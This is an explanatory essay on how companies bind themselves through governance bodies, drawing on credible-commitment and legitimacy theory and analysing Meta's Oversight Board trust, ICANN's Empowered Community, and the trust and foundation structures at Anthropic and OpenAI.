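# How AI developers bind themselves, compared with Meta's Oversight Board and ICANN

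## What is a self-binding governance device, and how can one be judged?

A self-binding governance device is a legal arrangement by which a company or its founders give some of their power to a body they do not fully control. The body can be a panel of experts, a board of trustees, a nonprofit or an assembly of interest groups. Such devices tend to appear where a private organization makes decisions that affect many people who never chose it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has one for disputes over what users may post. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, has one that lets its stakeholders remove its directors. More recently, two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have each given a separate body the power to choose most or all of their directors.

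A company can promise to use its power well, but it can usually withdraw that promise. A mission statement on a tax form, for example, is easy to edit. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 omitted the word "safely", which earlier filings had included.

### Promises that are hard to take back

Economists and political scientists call this the problem of credible commitment. A commitment is credible when the person who made it cannot go back on it, or would lose so much by doing so that they will not want to. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) is a well-known historical treatment of the problem, about English kings who needed loans.

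A king can win lenders' trust by behaving well long enough to earn a reputation, or by accepting rules that prevent him from cheating. North and Weingast found that rulers very seldom won trust through reputation. Under James I, the Crown raised a forced loan of £111,891 in 1604/5, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed the consent of Parliament, which represented wealth holders, to change its agreements. Government borrowing then rose more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders trusted the new rules.

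Reputation restrains only people who expect to benefit from it later. A king at war, with his throne at risk, cared far more about this year's money than about his credit in ten years' time. Kings also reneged when a better source of funds turned up: Edward I confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. A company founder with an excellent record may likewise break a promise when the company is running out of cash or a rival is about to overtake it, which is when the promise matters. North and Weingast think binding rules supplement reputation, rather than replace it, by constraining people when reputation no longer does.

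Stasavage (2002) revised the argument in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, saying that extra veto-holders can make a government's promises more credible, depending on whose interests they represent. A parliament of landowners, for example, may not care much whether the owners of capital are repaid. Similarly, a company does not bind itself very tightly by giving a veto to its founder's old friends.

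The power that a founder gives away also goes to somebody else. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, raise this problem with both AI developers. Each company raises money from investors who want a profit, then lets "self-appointed mission guardians" put its mission ahead of those investors and decide how much profit to sacrifice. Fried and Reiter call the resulting tension "potentially unmanageable". They know of one precedent, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's under its former owner Unilever, and Fortune (2026) described it as a spectacular failure. Their concern is for investors, but readers with no sympathy for investors also have reason to worry, because a guardian whom nobody chose and nobody can remove is another private power over the public.

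### Legitimacy

A body can bind a company tightly without having any good claim to the power it holds. Arguments over legitimacy are about that claim, and they often go wrong because the word has two meanings. According to Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, an institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. This distinction fits a private company well enough, though parts of their standard fit badly because they had in mind bodies that states create by agreement, like the World Trade Organization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* separates both senses from merely effective authority, the ability to get one's way without any right to, which a dominant technology company may have in plenty.

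Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy. An organization has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it because it serves their interests, moral legitimacy when they approve of its aims or methods, and cognitive legitimacy when they take it for granted and can hardly imagine an alternative. Black's *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* uses these categories to explain how private regulators behave. Pragmatic legitimacy is the least durable and cognitive legitimacy the most. Regulators also try to win acceptance by meeting the demands people make of them, reshaping those demands, or satisfying only the audiences most likely to support them. Popularity is therefore weak evidence that a body deserves its power.

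The strategy does not always work. ICANN modelled some of its procedures on those of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards group that the internet community widely trusts. Black cites the legal scholar Michael Froomkin, who judged that this borrowing largely failed and that ICANN was suited to technical coordination but not to broader policy.

It is harder to settle whose acceptance counts for a private body than for a state. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, defines political legitimacy as the acceptance and justification of shared rule by a community, so applying the definition requires knowing who belongs to that community. A state has its citizens, but an AI developer has investors, employees, customers, governments and everyone else affected by its products. Bernstein also observes that private schemes for social and environmental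 regulation face far stricter democratic demands than schemes run by states. States largely write the norms by which others judge their joint institutions, while a private scheme has to satisfy its own participants, fit in with states' rules, and answer to affected groups who increasingly want to take part. Bernstein and Cashore (2007), in *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?*, describe winning this kind of acceptance as a three-phase process in which calculations of advantage explain less as a scheme matures, and participants have to come to think the scheme appropriate.

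Writers on the European Union also commonly divide legitimacy by stage of government. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, use "input" for citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to them, "throughput" for the quality of the procedure between input and results, and "output" for the results. Good results and wide participation can each make up for a lack of the other. Good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, but bad procedure can discredit both. This is awkward for companies, because procedure is the part they can most easily supply on their own. Haggart and Iglesias Keller, in *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance*, applied the scheme to Meta's Oversight Board before it had decided any cases, and rated it strongest on procedure, weak on participation and doubtful on results.

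### The legal tools

Founders build these devices from a fairly small set of legal tools, many of them from the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate.

A company's charter can divide its shares into classes with different voting rights. Technology founders often keep a class with ten votes per share, which lets them control a company while owning a modest part of it. A charter can also give a separate body a class of shares whose main use is to elect directors. In both arrangements, voting power is not proportional to financial stake, so the stake is a poor guide to who runs the company.

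Directors, whoever elects them, have fiduciary duties to take care over their decisions and to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary corporation, those interests mean the shareholders' financial return, at least in the long run, and a director who wants to spend heavily on a mission has to justify it in those terms. A public benefit corporation (PBC) loosens this constraint because it is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. In practice, the form gives directors room to pursue the benefit but does less to force them to. As Ebrahim points out, the board decides how to weigh those interests and what to report about the company's benefits and harms. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance, and the people the benefit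 is meant to reach cannot.

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders to pay. It can own a profit-making business, but its board members may not take a share of the earnings. A charity must use its assets for its purpose, and the state attorney general can go to court on the public's behalf to enforce this. Public authorities have the most leverage when a charity wants to become a business. When the California health insurer Health Net made that change in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a nonprofit health foundation. Ebrahim cites this as a stricter bargain than OpenAI's.

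In a trust, by contrast, the settlor creates the trust and puts assets into it, the trustee manages them, and the beneficiaries can sue if the trustee manages them badly. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries, so nobody has an obvious reason to sue. Courts used to refuse such trusts unless the trustee was willing to carry out the purpose anyway, which was typically the upkeep of a grave, the care of an animal or the saying of masses. *Independence With a Purpose*, by Thomas, Duda and Maurer, recounts this history and explains why Delaware appeals to companies. Delaware's statute sets no time limit, while the model code that 35 states have adopted in some form limits most such trusts to 21 years. Delaware also lets the settlor change the trustees' duties and in some cases remove those duties. A settlor can make the trust irrevocable, giving up the right to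 take the money back, or can write in a continuing say over how the trustees use it.

Two further devices determine how long the guardians keep their powers. On a self-perpetuating board, the sitting members choose their successors, so neither the founder nor any other outsider has a say. An override clause lets others change or end the guardians' powers without their consent. Anthropic has such a clause, which it calls a failsafe and critics call a kill switch.

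### Eight questions

Buchanan and Keohane say accountability has three elements: standards the powerful are supposed to meet, information about whether they meet them, and some way to penalize them if they do not. They add that it matters who holds the powerful to account. The World Bank was highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, but this did little for the people living under its rules. So outsiders need enough information to dispute the standards themselves, and public reasons for the most important decisions. An institution that persistently withholds such information creates a presumption against itself.

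With the lesson from North and Weingast about rules that a ruler can revise, this yields eight questions to put to any device.

1. Who appoints the members? A founder who picks all of them can pick people who agree.
2. Who can remove them? Members who could lose their seats over an unwelcome vote may not cast it.
3. Who pays? Money already in an irrevocable trust gives more protection than a yearly grant, although a trust can run dry too.
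4. Who can change the rules? If the founder can, the other protections last only as long as the founder likes them.
5. Who can enforce them? A duty that nobody has standing to take to court is close to a promise.
6. What can the body decide? Electing directors or blocking a product is a different order of power from giving advice.
7. What must it publish? Outsiders cannot judge decisions they never hear about.
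8. Can outsiders challenge it? They might do so through an appeal, a lawsuit or a vote to remove members.

The answers on appointments, removal, money and rule changes measure founder independence, which is how well the body is protected from the people or company that created it. The answers on enforcement, publication and challenge mostly measure outside accountability, which is how far people outside the company can learn what the body does, challenge it, or remove its members. How much either matters depends on what the body can decide.

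Brackwater is an invented AI company. Its founders put $300 million into an irrevocable purpose trust and name five trustees, who will choose their successors. Nobody else can remove them. The trust holds a special share that elects four of Brackwater's seven directors. Each year it publishes only the trustees' names. Shareholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent, but only with 80% of the votes.

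The founders can rewrite the trust by themselves, including the clauses on appointment and removal, although much of its design looks strong. They chose the first trustees but will not choose the next ones. If the trust costs $10 million a year to run, its money will last thirty years even without interest. Four of the seven directors can dismiss the chief executive. But the 80% threshold does not stop the founders, who own 30% of the shares at ten votes each, while everyone else has one vote a share. That gives the founders 300 of every 370 votes, or 81%. If they sold shares until they held 28%, and the sold shares dropped to one vote each, they would have 79.5% of the vote and could no longer rewrite the trust alone.

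Brackwater does worse on accountability to people other than its founders. Its trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, it is not a charity that an attorney general would protect, and outsiders learn almost nothing about what the trustees do. If the founders deleted the override clause, the trust would be highly independent of them, but five people whom the public has no evident reason to trust and no way to remove would permanently control the board of an AI company.

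Legal rights can also fail when their holders lack leverage. *Artificial Intelligence*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives the example of OpenAI's nonprofit board. The board used its right to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but a powerful investor and an irreplaceable workforce got him reinstated. Answering the eight questions therefore requires the record of what happened when someone tested the device, as well as its documents.

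### The four cases

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms, and the Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable purpose trust.

ICANN coordinates the system that lets a web address lead to the right computer. Its stakeholder groups act through a legal body called the Empowered Community, which can reject certain board decisions and remove directors.

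Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation whose Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The trust is a purpose trust and acts through a special class of shares.

OpenAI runs its business through a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors, and a committee of the Foundation's board can stop a product release on safety grounds.

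## How independent of Meta does its trust make the Oversight Board?

The outside experts on the Oversight Board are well protected while they decide cases. Meta cannot fire them, rewrite their rulings or take back money it has already given. But Meta appoints the trustees who oversee the Board, and it can let the Board's funding run out.

### The layers between Meta and the Board

Meta, then called Facebook, created the Oversight Board Trust, a purpose trust, on 16 October 2019 through an agreement with Brown Brothers Harriman's trust company in Delaware. As corporate trustee, the trust company holds the money and keeps the books. Individual trustees, of whom there were six in August 2023, make most of the other decisions.

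Apart from cash, the trust's main asset is a company, Oversight Board LLC, formed the following day. The individual trustees are also its managers. The company hires the staff, pays the bills and signs a contract with each Board member. Under the company agreement (Oversight Board, 2023), the managers oversee the Board's general process but may not interfere with its choice of cases or its rulings.

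The Board is essentially a group of people under contract to that company. Its charter defines its authority, and its bylaws cover procedure. If the documents conflict, the trust agreement prevails, followed by the company agreement, the charter, and then the bylaws.

This ranking can matter because the documents set different limits on the number of trustees. The Oversight Board's bylaws of June 2025 allow at most six individual trustees, while the trust agreement allows eleven. On paper, then, Meta could have added five trustees to the six of 2023, and its new appointees would have become a majority once one of the six left and Meta filled the seat.

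### What Meta gave up and what it kept

Under the trust agreement, included in full in the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), the trust is irrevocable and Meta gives up all interest in the property it puts in. If the individual trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, whatever is left goes to organizations that protect free expression, not back to Meta, though Meta would help choose them.

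Although the trust is irrevocable, the individual trustees can amend the agreement if Meta and the corporate trustee consent. Meta therefore cannot rewrite the trust alone, which is better protection than the invented company Brackwater offered. But the trustees cannot remove any of Meta's powers without its agreement. They need Meta's consent under fourteen provisions in all, including those on forming new companies, moving money to another trust and investing in anything except one government money market fund. Meta can permanently give up any of its powers at any time by written notice, but in August 2023 it still had the important ones.

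| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Take back money already in the trust | Nobody |
| Give the trust more of Meta's money | Meta alone |
| Appoint individual trustees and their chair | Meta alone |
| Amend the trust agreement | Individual trustees, with the consent of Meta and the corporate trustee |
| Amend the Board's charter | Majorities of the individual trustees and of the Board, with Meta's consent |
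| Appoint a Board member | The Board by majority vote, then the individual trustees as managers |
| Remove a Board member early | The individual trustees as managers, only for breaking the code of conduct |
| Change the rules on what users may post | Meta alone |

Meta also has a right to swap any of the trust's assets for others of equal value. It has this right so that it counts as the owner of the assets for federal income tax purposes. The corporate trustee has to check that the values match, so a swap should not leave the trust poorer. The clause has no exception for the trust's ownership of the company that runs the Board, though Meta would struggle to reconcile such a swap with the trust's purpose.

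Meta's greatest power over personnel is its choice of trustees. It picks them and their chair, whose vote breaks ties, though it cannot pick a sitting Board member. After a trustee's first two years, and about every three years after that, Meta has a window in which it can direct the trustee to resign without giving a reason. A trustee who resigned would lose pay of $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation.

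Meta can also remove a trustee mid-term if anyone, in any country, has filed a formal complaint with law enforcement accusing the trustee of gross negligence, willful misconduct or certain crimes, even if the complaint has no merit. But Meta cannot stop the trust from functioning by leaving seats empty. If there are fewer than three individual trustees and Meta has not filled the gap within 90 days, a trustee can ask a court to fill it, or the corporate trustee can appoint somebody.

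Meta has less control over the Board's members. Facebook chose the first co-chairs and recruited the rest of the original Board with them, but a committee of members now finds the candidates. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total. The bylaws bar the managers from removing a member over a content decision. Removal for misconduct requires a decision by the individual managers and the consent of the individual trustees, but these are the same people, so the second approval is not a separate check.

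To remove a member whose rulings infuriated it, Meta would have to wait for the trustees' terms to end, appoint more obliging trustees, and hope that they found a breach of the code of conduct. That could take years and would look terrible, so cutting the budget would be much easier.

The Board has gained some control over its own affairs. Under the 2023 company agreement, the co-chairs could interview candidates for director but had no say in the appointment. Under the 2025 bylaws, they serve as managers and take part in approving the budget and in hiring and dismissing the executive director. Meta still receives the trust's accounts every month, and the managers and co-chairs meet with the company at least twice a year to discuss budgets, staffing and plans, though they may not discuss cases.

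### Why the next payment is Meta's choice

Meta gave the trust $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. When the Oversight Board announced the second contribution, it said the money was irrevocable and the trustees could spend it only on the trust's purpose. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters as cited by Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*.

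Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled more cuts for the next two years, and told members that it might stop paying after 2028, according to unnamed sources in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. The staff were expecting another round of layoffs. Platformer linked the cuts to Meta's need to save money for its AI infrastructure, and reported that Meta was also sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions.

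In May 2026 Meta agreed to a "top-up" that would extend the Board's funding through 2028. The co-chair Paolo Carozza gave no amount in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. Reuters put it at $13 million, and MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* and heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* repeat that figure. If the $13 million has to cover all of 2028, it is less than half the yearly minimum that Meta accepted in 2024.

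All these payments go into the same irrevocable trust, but irrevocability protects only money already paid in. The trust agreement doesn't require anyone to contribute more, except that Meta must cover some insurance costs during the start-up period. The corporate trustee may send Meta a financial report and recommend a further payment, which Meta can make or refuse in its "sole and absolute discretion". Meta does promise in the bylaws to fund the trust upfront for at least six years, but the bylaws also let it use the trust's reports on the Board's effectiveness to decide what to give later.

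If Meta stopped contributing when the trust had $45 million and the Board was spending $30 million a year, Meta could not withdraw the $45 million, but the Board would have eighteen months to find another donor or close. Any American person or company may add money to the trust if the corporate trustee accepts it, and a donor that runs a platform commits to following the Board's rulings on that platform. So far, though, the Board's survival has depended on Meta.

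The trust still gives the Board some independence. A company that paid the Board monthly could stop the day after an unwelcome ruling, whereas Meta has to wait until the fund runs down. The kings North and Weingast describe broke their promises when they were short of money, and a fund already in the trustees' hands is a decent defence against that. A fund that needs refilling every few years is a weaker defence, because the Board's members and staff know roughly when Meta will next decide whether to refill it.

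### What the Board can decide

A user who loses an appeal within Meta has fifteen days to ask the Board for a review. Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to take and normally gives each to a panel of five members, including at least one from the region the post mainly affects. The whole Board sees the draft ruling and can send the case to a new panel by majority vote. Meta may check the ruling for private information but may not change its substance.

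Meta must then carry out the ruling within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it judges that it has the technical and operational capacity. The bylaws make the Board's decisions on individual posts binding. The trust agreement uses slightly softer wording, in which Meta and any other contributors "commit that they and their respective platforms intend to follow" those decisions.

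The Board can also give policy advice, either as recommendations attached to a ruling or, at Meta's request, as a policy advisory opinion. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but can reject the advice.

In June 2023 the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also urged Meta to suspend his accounts for six months. Meta took down the video, as the ruling required, but declined to suspend the accounts.

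The best-known test came earlier, after Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021 and asked the Board to review the decision. The Board upheld the suspension in May, but said that an indefinite penalty had no basis in Facebook's rules and gave the company six months to choose a proper one. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. It had also refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, including one about how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The bylaws let Meta refuse a request for information if it decides, for instance, that the Board does not reasonably need it.

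The Board is quite independent of Meta in using its power, but that power covers very little of what Meta does. The Board cannot review private messages, WhatsApp, Marketplace listings or Meta's decisions on intellectual property, unless Meta chooses to allow it. It has no vote on products or on the ranking systems that determine which posts people see. The trust elects none of Meta's directors, and the arrangement does not affect the voting control of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, whose shares carry ten votes each.

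### The record

Few appeals reach a panel. The Board's first annual report, which covered October 2020 to December 2021, recorded more than a million appeals and 20 decisions, 14 of which went against Meta. The Board was trying to pick cases that raised wider problems, so the 70% rate does not mean that Meta gets most of its decisions wrong. For nearly everyone who appeals, the Board is not a practical remedy, and it can affect users whose cases it does not hear only through its recommendations.

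From 2020 to 2025 the Board made over 300 recommendations and Meta implemented about 75% of them, according to MediaPost and Social Media Today. The count probably comes from the Board, which tracks its recommendations publicly and has some reason to present the relationship as productive because it depends on Meta for money. The percentage also counts a small clarification of a rule the same as a costly change to enforcement. Even so, if anything like 225 recommendations (75% of 300) led Meta to change something, the Board has had far more effect through its advice, which Meta can ignore whenever the stakes are high enough, than through its binding rulings.

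### The policy change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside organizations to fact-check posts in the United States and would replace that program with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech, notably about immigration and gender, and limited its automated searches to the more serious violations.

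The Board had no vote on any of this. Meta could have asked it for a policy advisory opinion first but did not. The change was probably the most important to Meta's speech rules since the Board began work, and it did not violate the trust agreement, charter or bylaws.

The Board at first welcomed Meta's decision to revise its approach to fact-checking and looked forward to hearing the details. In April 2025, when it published its first rulings to deal with the new policies, it criticized Meta for announcing them hastily and outside its regular procedure, without publishing any sign that it had first examined their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess those effects and to study how well Community Notes works compared with fact-checking. In the same rulings, it ordered Meta to take down posts that had encouraged violence during the 2024 riots in Britain, but let it leave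 up two videos about transgender people. The new policies remained in force.

In September 2026, Meta was planning to expand Community Notes with a test in 16 Latin American countries. The Board saw advantages for free expression but warned about the risks of dropping independent fact-checks, as the German site FinanzNachrichten reported in *Meta* (2026).

### Does the Board lend Meta credit it has not earned?

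Critics have suspected from the beginning that the Board mainly serves to improve Meta's reputation. The media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan argued in *Wired* in 2020 that the Board would have no influence over anything that mattered, because it would hear appeals about single posts while the company kept control of its algorithms and advertising. In terms of legitimacy, the worry is that people see a careful procedure for a handful of posts and conclude that Meta has a right to the much larger power it exercises elsewhere.

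The Board's defenders mostly accept that Meta benefits. Kate Klonick, a law professor whom Facebook allowed to watch it design the Board, recognized in a 2020 *Yale Law Journal* article that the company had its own reasons to hand its most contentious decisions to somebody else. She still thought the Board had great potential to give users a part in governing the platform and a right to fair procedure. Evelyn Douek, another legal scholar, argued in 2019 that the Board could expose blind spots in Facebook's policymaking and make the company defend its rules in public. People who disagree with a rule may accept it more readily once they have heard the reasons. Both arguments can hold even if the Board doesn't control Meta and Meta acts partly out of self-interest.

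The critics could point to Carozza's announcement of the 2026 top-up, in which he praised Meta's leadership in supporting a body that holds it to a level of independent public scrutiny "that other companies have not yet embraced". It is awkward for an overseer to praise the company it oversees while thanking it for money, although what he said about other companies is true of most social media companies.

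The Board kept criticizing Meta after the $13 million top-up, which supports the defenders' case. Within days, the Board found that one of Meta's account bans raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In October, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on Meta's handling of an Instagram account named "No Kings" and of the elections in Brazil. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reported that they told Meta to make its election-related enforcement more transparent and consistent.

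Klonick and Douek's case for the Board therefore holds up reasonably well as a case for public argument, but the events of January 2025 count heavily against any larger claim. Douek hoped that the Board would improve Meta's policymaking. Meta showed that it could make policy without the Board and explain itself later, or not at all.

### The Board's move into AI

The Oversight Board already rules on AI-generated posts. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a British local politician because it found that the video contained hate speech against refugees. This was ordinary work for the Board, which still had to decide whether one post should stay on Facebook.

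The Board now wants a larger role. Carozza wrote in May 2026 that it would share the lessons of social media with AI developers. The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) is an open letter of 1 October to the people building AI. The timing makes sense because the Board's only large funder may leave after 2028. According to Platformer, one option under discussion was to break with Meta and have the trust create a new entity to do similar work for other technology platforms.

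The original agreement of the Oversight Board Trust (2019) limited the trust's purpose to supporting a board that would rule on content and advise on Facebook's policies. The 2023 amendment widened it to independent decisions, review and advice about content on "one or more online platforms". That wording might cover a panel that reviewed what a chatbot may say, but probably not one that decided whether a developer could release a dangerous model. To spend the trust's money on the second kind of panel, the trustees would probably have to amend the agreement, which requires Meta's consent. They would also need Meta's consent to form a new company directly under the trust, even one meant to make the Board less dependent on Meta.

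## What power does ICANN's community hold over its board, and has it used it?

ICANN's community can dismiss every director except the president, reject a budget and block changes to the most important bylaws. By mid-2026 it had approved bylaw changes several times, but it had never dismissed a director or rejected anything. It also had no vote on the proposed sale of the .org registry, which was probably ICANN's most contentious decision since 2016.

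### Elections that the board could cancel

ICANN decides which endings, such as .org or .africa, go into the central list of the domain name system, and it contracts with the organizations that run the generic ones. It also allocates blocks of internet addresses to five regional registries. Its bylaws forbid it to regulate what people put online. But almost nobody can reach sites under an ending that ICANN leaves off the list, so ICANN has a good deal of power.

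For years the computer scientist Jon Postel did much of this work at the University of Southern California under contracts with the US government. In 1998 the Commerce Department asked the private sector to form a nonprofit to take over. Postel and the lawyer Joe Sims drafted the plans and recruited the first directors without an election. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (1998) made it a California nonprofit public-benefit corporation, so the state's attorney general can enforce its charitable purpose, a power that became important two decades later.

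ICANN's founders had promised that internet users would eventually choose about half the board, and its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (1999) included an article on membership. In 2000 ICANN held an online election for five seats, one for each region of the world. Anyone over 16 with an email address and a postal address could register. About 158,000 people did, 76,000 activated their memberships, and 34,000 voted. Europeans elected Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, and North Americans elected Karl Auerbach, an engineer and one of ICANN's harshest critics.

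Auerbach then asked to see the corporation's records. ICANN wanted him to accept restrictions first, so he sued, and in July 2002 a Los Angeles judge ordered ICANN to let him inspect them. By then the board was already planning to abolish his seat. ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, had argued in February that worldwide online elections were unworkable. His argument had merit, because the 34,000 voters were a tiny share of the world's internet users, and rival national campaigns had driven many of the registrations in Asia. In October the board replaced the elected seats with ones filled by a nominating committee.

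The voters had no legal means of stopping this. ICANN had made sure they were not "members" under California law, and the board could amend the bylaws on its own. The elections gave outsiders a real say over who ran ICANN, but only as long as the board tolerated the results.

### The end of the American contract

After ICANN stopped holding elections, the main outside check on it was the US government. The NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, held the contract under which ICANN maintained the central list. In March 2012 the NTIA turned down every bid for a new contract, including ICANN's, because none met its requirements. ICANN won the contract that summer with a better bid.

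Other governments disliked having the United States in this position, especially after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 the NTIA announced that it would give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental organization took its place. The stakeholder groups pointed out that the board would then no longer risk losing its contract. The NTIA accepted that ICANN had to strengthen its accountability before the handover.

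The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. Four states had sued to keep it in force, but a federal judge in Texas refused to intervene on 30 September.

### Member or designator?

A working group drawn from ICANN's stakeholder groups designed the replacement. It had to decide what legal relationship the community should have with the corporation, and it had two main options under California law.

Members of a California nonprofit have rights that its board cannot remove just by amending the bylaws. They can elect and remove directors, vote on a merger or a sale of nearly all the assets, and inspect the accounts. They can also sue on the corporation's behalf if its directors harm it, and vote to dissolve it. A designator can appoint directors and remove them without giving a reason, but any other power it has must come from the bylaws.

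In its August 2015 draft, the working group proposed making the stakeholder groups, acting together, ICANN's only member. ICANN's board objected that this would give sweeping and untested powers to groups with no duty to look after the corporation as a whole, and proposed binding arbitration instead. Some in the working group saw this as the board protecting itself. But the board's cooperation was essential to the handover, and the Obama administration, which supported the handover, had little more than a year left in office.

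At a meeting in Dublin that October, the working group moved to the designator model. Its lawyers had advised that the power to dismiss the board would be enough to enforce the community's other powers, because directors who ignored its rejection of a budget could lose their seats. According to btw.media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member*, the designers also wanted to avoid creating a mass membership with uncertain legal duties, or pretending that the world's internet users could be listed on a corporate register.

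The reformers then wrote some of a member's rights into the bylaws. One is a limited right to inspect accounts, and its clause cites the section of California law that gives members this right. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), a group may see accounting records about ICANN as a whole but not the underlying documents, and ICANN may refuse a request it thinks has a commercial or political motive. The community gave up the rights to sue on ICANN's behalf and to dissolve it.

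Still, the designator is far better protected than the voters of 2000 were. Its powers are in the "fundamental" bylaws, which can change only if three quarters of the directors agree and the community approves. The designator can go to court to enforce its rights, and ICANN has promised not to argue that the designator lacks standing to sue.

### What the Empowered Community can do

The designator is the Empowered Community, a California association of five groups with one vote each:

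- the Address Supporting Organization (ASO), which represents the regional address registries
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO), for the managers of endings such as .uk
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which combines registries, registrars, businesses and noncommercial users
- the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), for individual internet users
- the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), for governments

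The board has sixteen voting directors. The ASO, ccNSO and GNSO choose two each, and the At-Large users choose one. The Nominating Committee, most of whose voting members come from these same groups, chooses eight. The Empowered Community formally appoints these fifteen but must accept every nominee. ICANN's president holds the last seat automatically. Directors must act in ICANN's interests, not as delegates of the group that picked them.

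| Power | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Remove a director chosen by the Nominating Committee | Three groups, with at most one against |
| Remove a director chosen by one of the groups | Three quarters of that group |
| Remove the whole board except the president | Four groups, with at most one against |
| Reject a budget, operating plan or strategic plan | Four groups, with at most one against |
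| Reject a change to an ordinary bylaw | Three groups, with at most one against |
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw or the articles of incorporation, or a sale of nearly all ICANN's assets | Three groups, with at most one against |
| Inspect accounting records and board minutes | Any one group |
| Make ICANN hire an outside firm to investigate alleged fraud or gross mismanagement | Any three groups |

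If the board adopted a measure largely because the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) had reached a consensus in favor of it, the GAC cannot vote on a challenge to that measure, and three votes are enough where the community would normally need four.

To make removal work in practice, the reformers required each director to sign a resignation letter before taking a seat. The letter takes effect automatically if the community votes to remove that director. If the community recalls the whole board, it must name interim directors at the same time, who can serve for up to 120 days while the groups choose permanent ones.

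The community can accept or reject bylaws the board proposes, but it cannot propose its own. Twelve of the sixteen directors can also remove a colleague without cause, and the bylaws then require the Empowered Community to consent "without deliberation", so a group could lose a director it was happy with.

### How to reject a budget

ICANN's board approved a budget in May 2026. The timetable for rejecting it started on 11 May, according to Wheeler (2026) in *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*, and the bylaws determine the remaining dates.

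1. By 1 June, 21 days later, somebody has to persuade one of the five groups to petition against the budget. The petition must rest on a significant issue that someone raised when ICANN asked for public comments on the draft.
2. By 8 June, another group has to support the petition.
3. By 29 June, ICANN holds a public forum, which directors and the chief financial officer are expected to attend. The forum itself decides nothing.
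4. By 20 July, each group votes for rejection, votes against it or abstains. A group that misses the deadline counts as abstaining. Rejection needs four votes in favor and no more than one against.

In fact, no group petitioned, and the process ended at the first step.

ICANN's financial year begins on 1 July, so a dispute that went the full 70 days would have run nearly three weeks into it. The board would have had to adopt a temporary caretaker budget in the meantime. If the community had rejected the disputed budget, that budget would have been void from the start, and the board would have had to consider the community's reasons before writing another. The community could reject the new budget too, but it could not impose its own figures. The board may also spend outside any budget on unforeseen expenses that ICANN's mission requires.

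Rejecting a budget takes votes from four of the five groups, so any two can block a rejection by doing nothing. If governments abstained, as they did on bylaw changes in July 2026, all four remaining groups would have to vote to reject the budget.

### The Independent Review Process

People outside the five groups can challenge ICANN through the Independent Review Process, a form of arbitration. Any person, company or group can bring a claim if an act or omission by ICANN's board or staff has broken its articles or bylaws and directly harmed them. The process excludes a few kinds of dispute, including those over who runs a country's domain.

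Three arbitrators hear each case. The claimant and ICANN pick one each, and those two pick the third. All three are supposed to come from a standing panel of at least seven experts, whom the stakeholder groups nominate and the board confirms. For years after 2016 ICANN had no such panel, so the arbitrators had to be found elsewhere. They examine the facts afresh, but they may not replace a reasonable business judgment by the board with their own.

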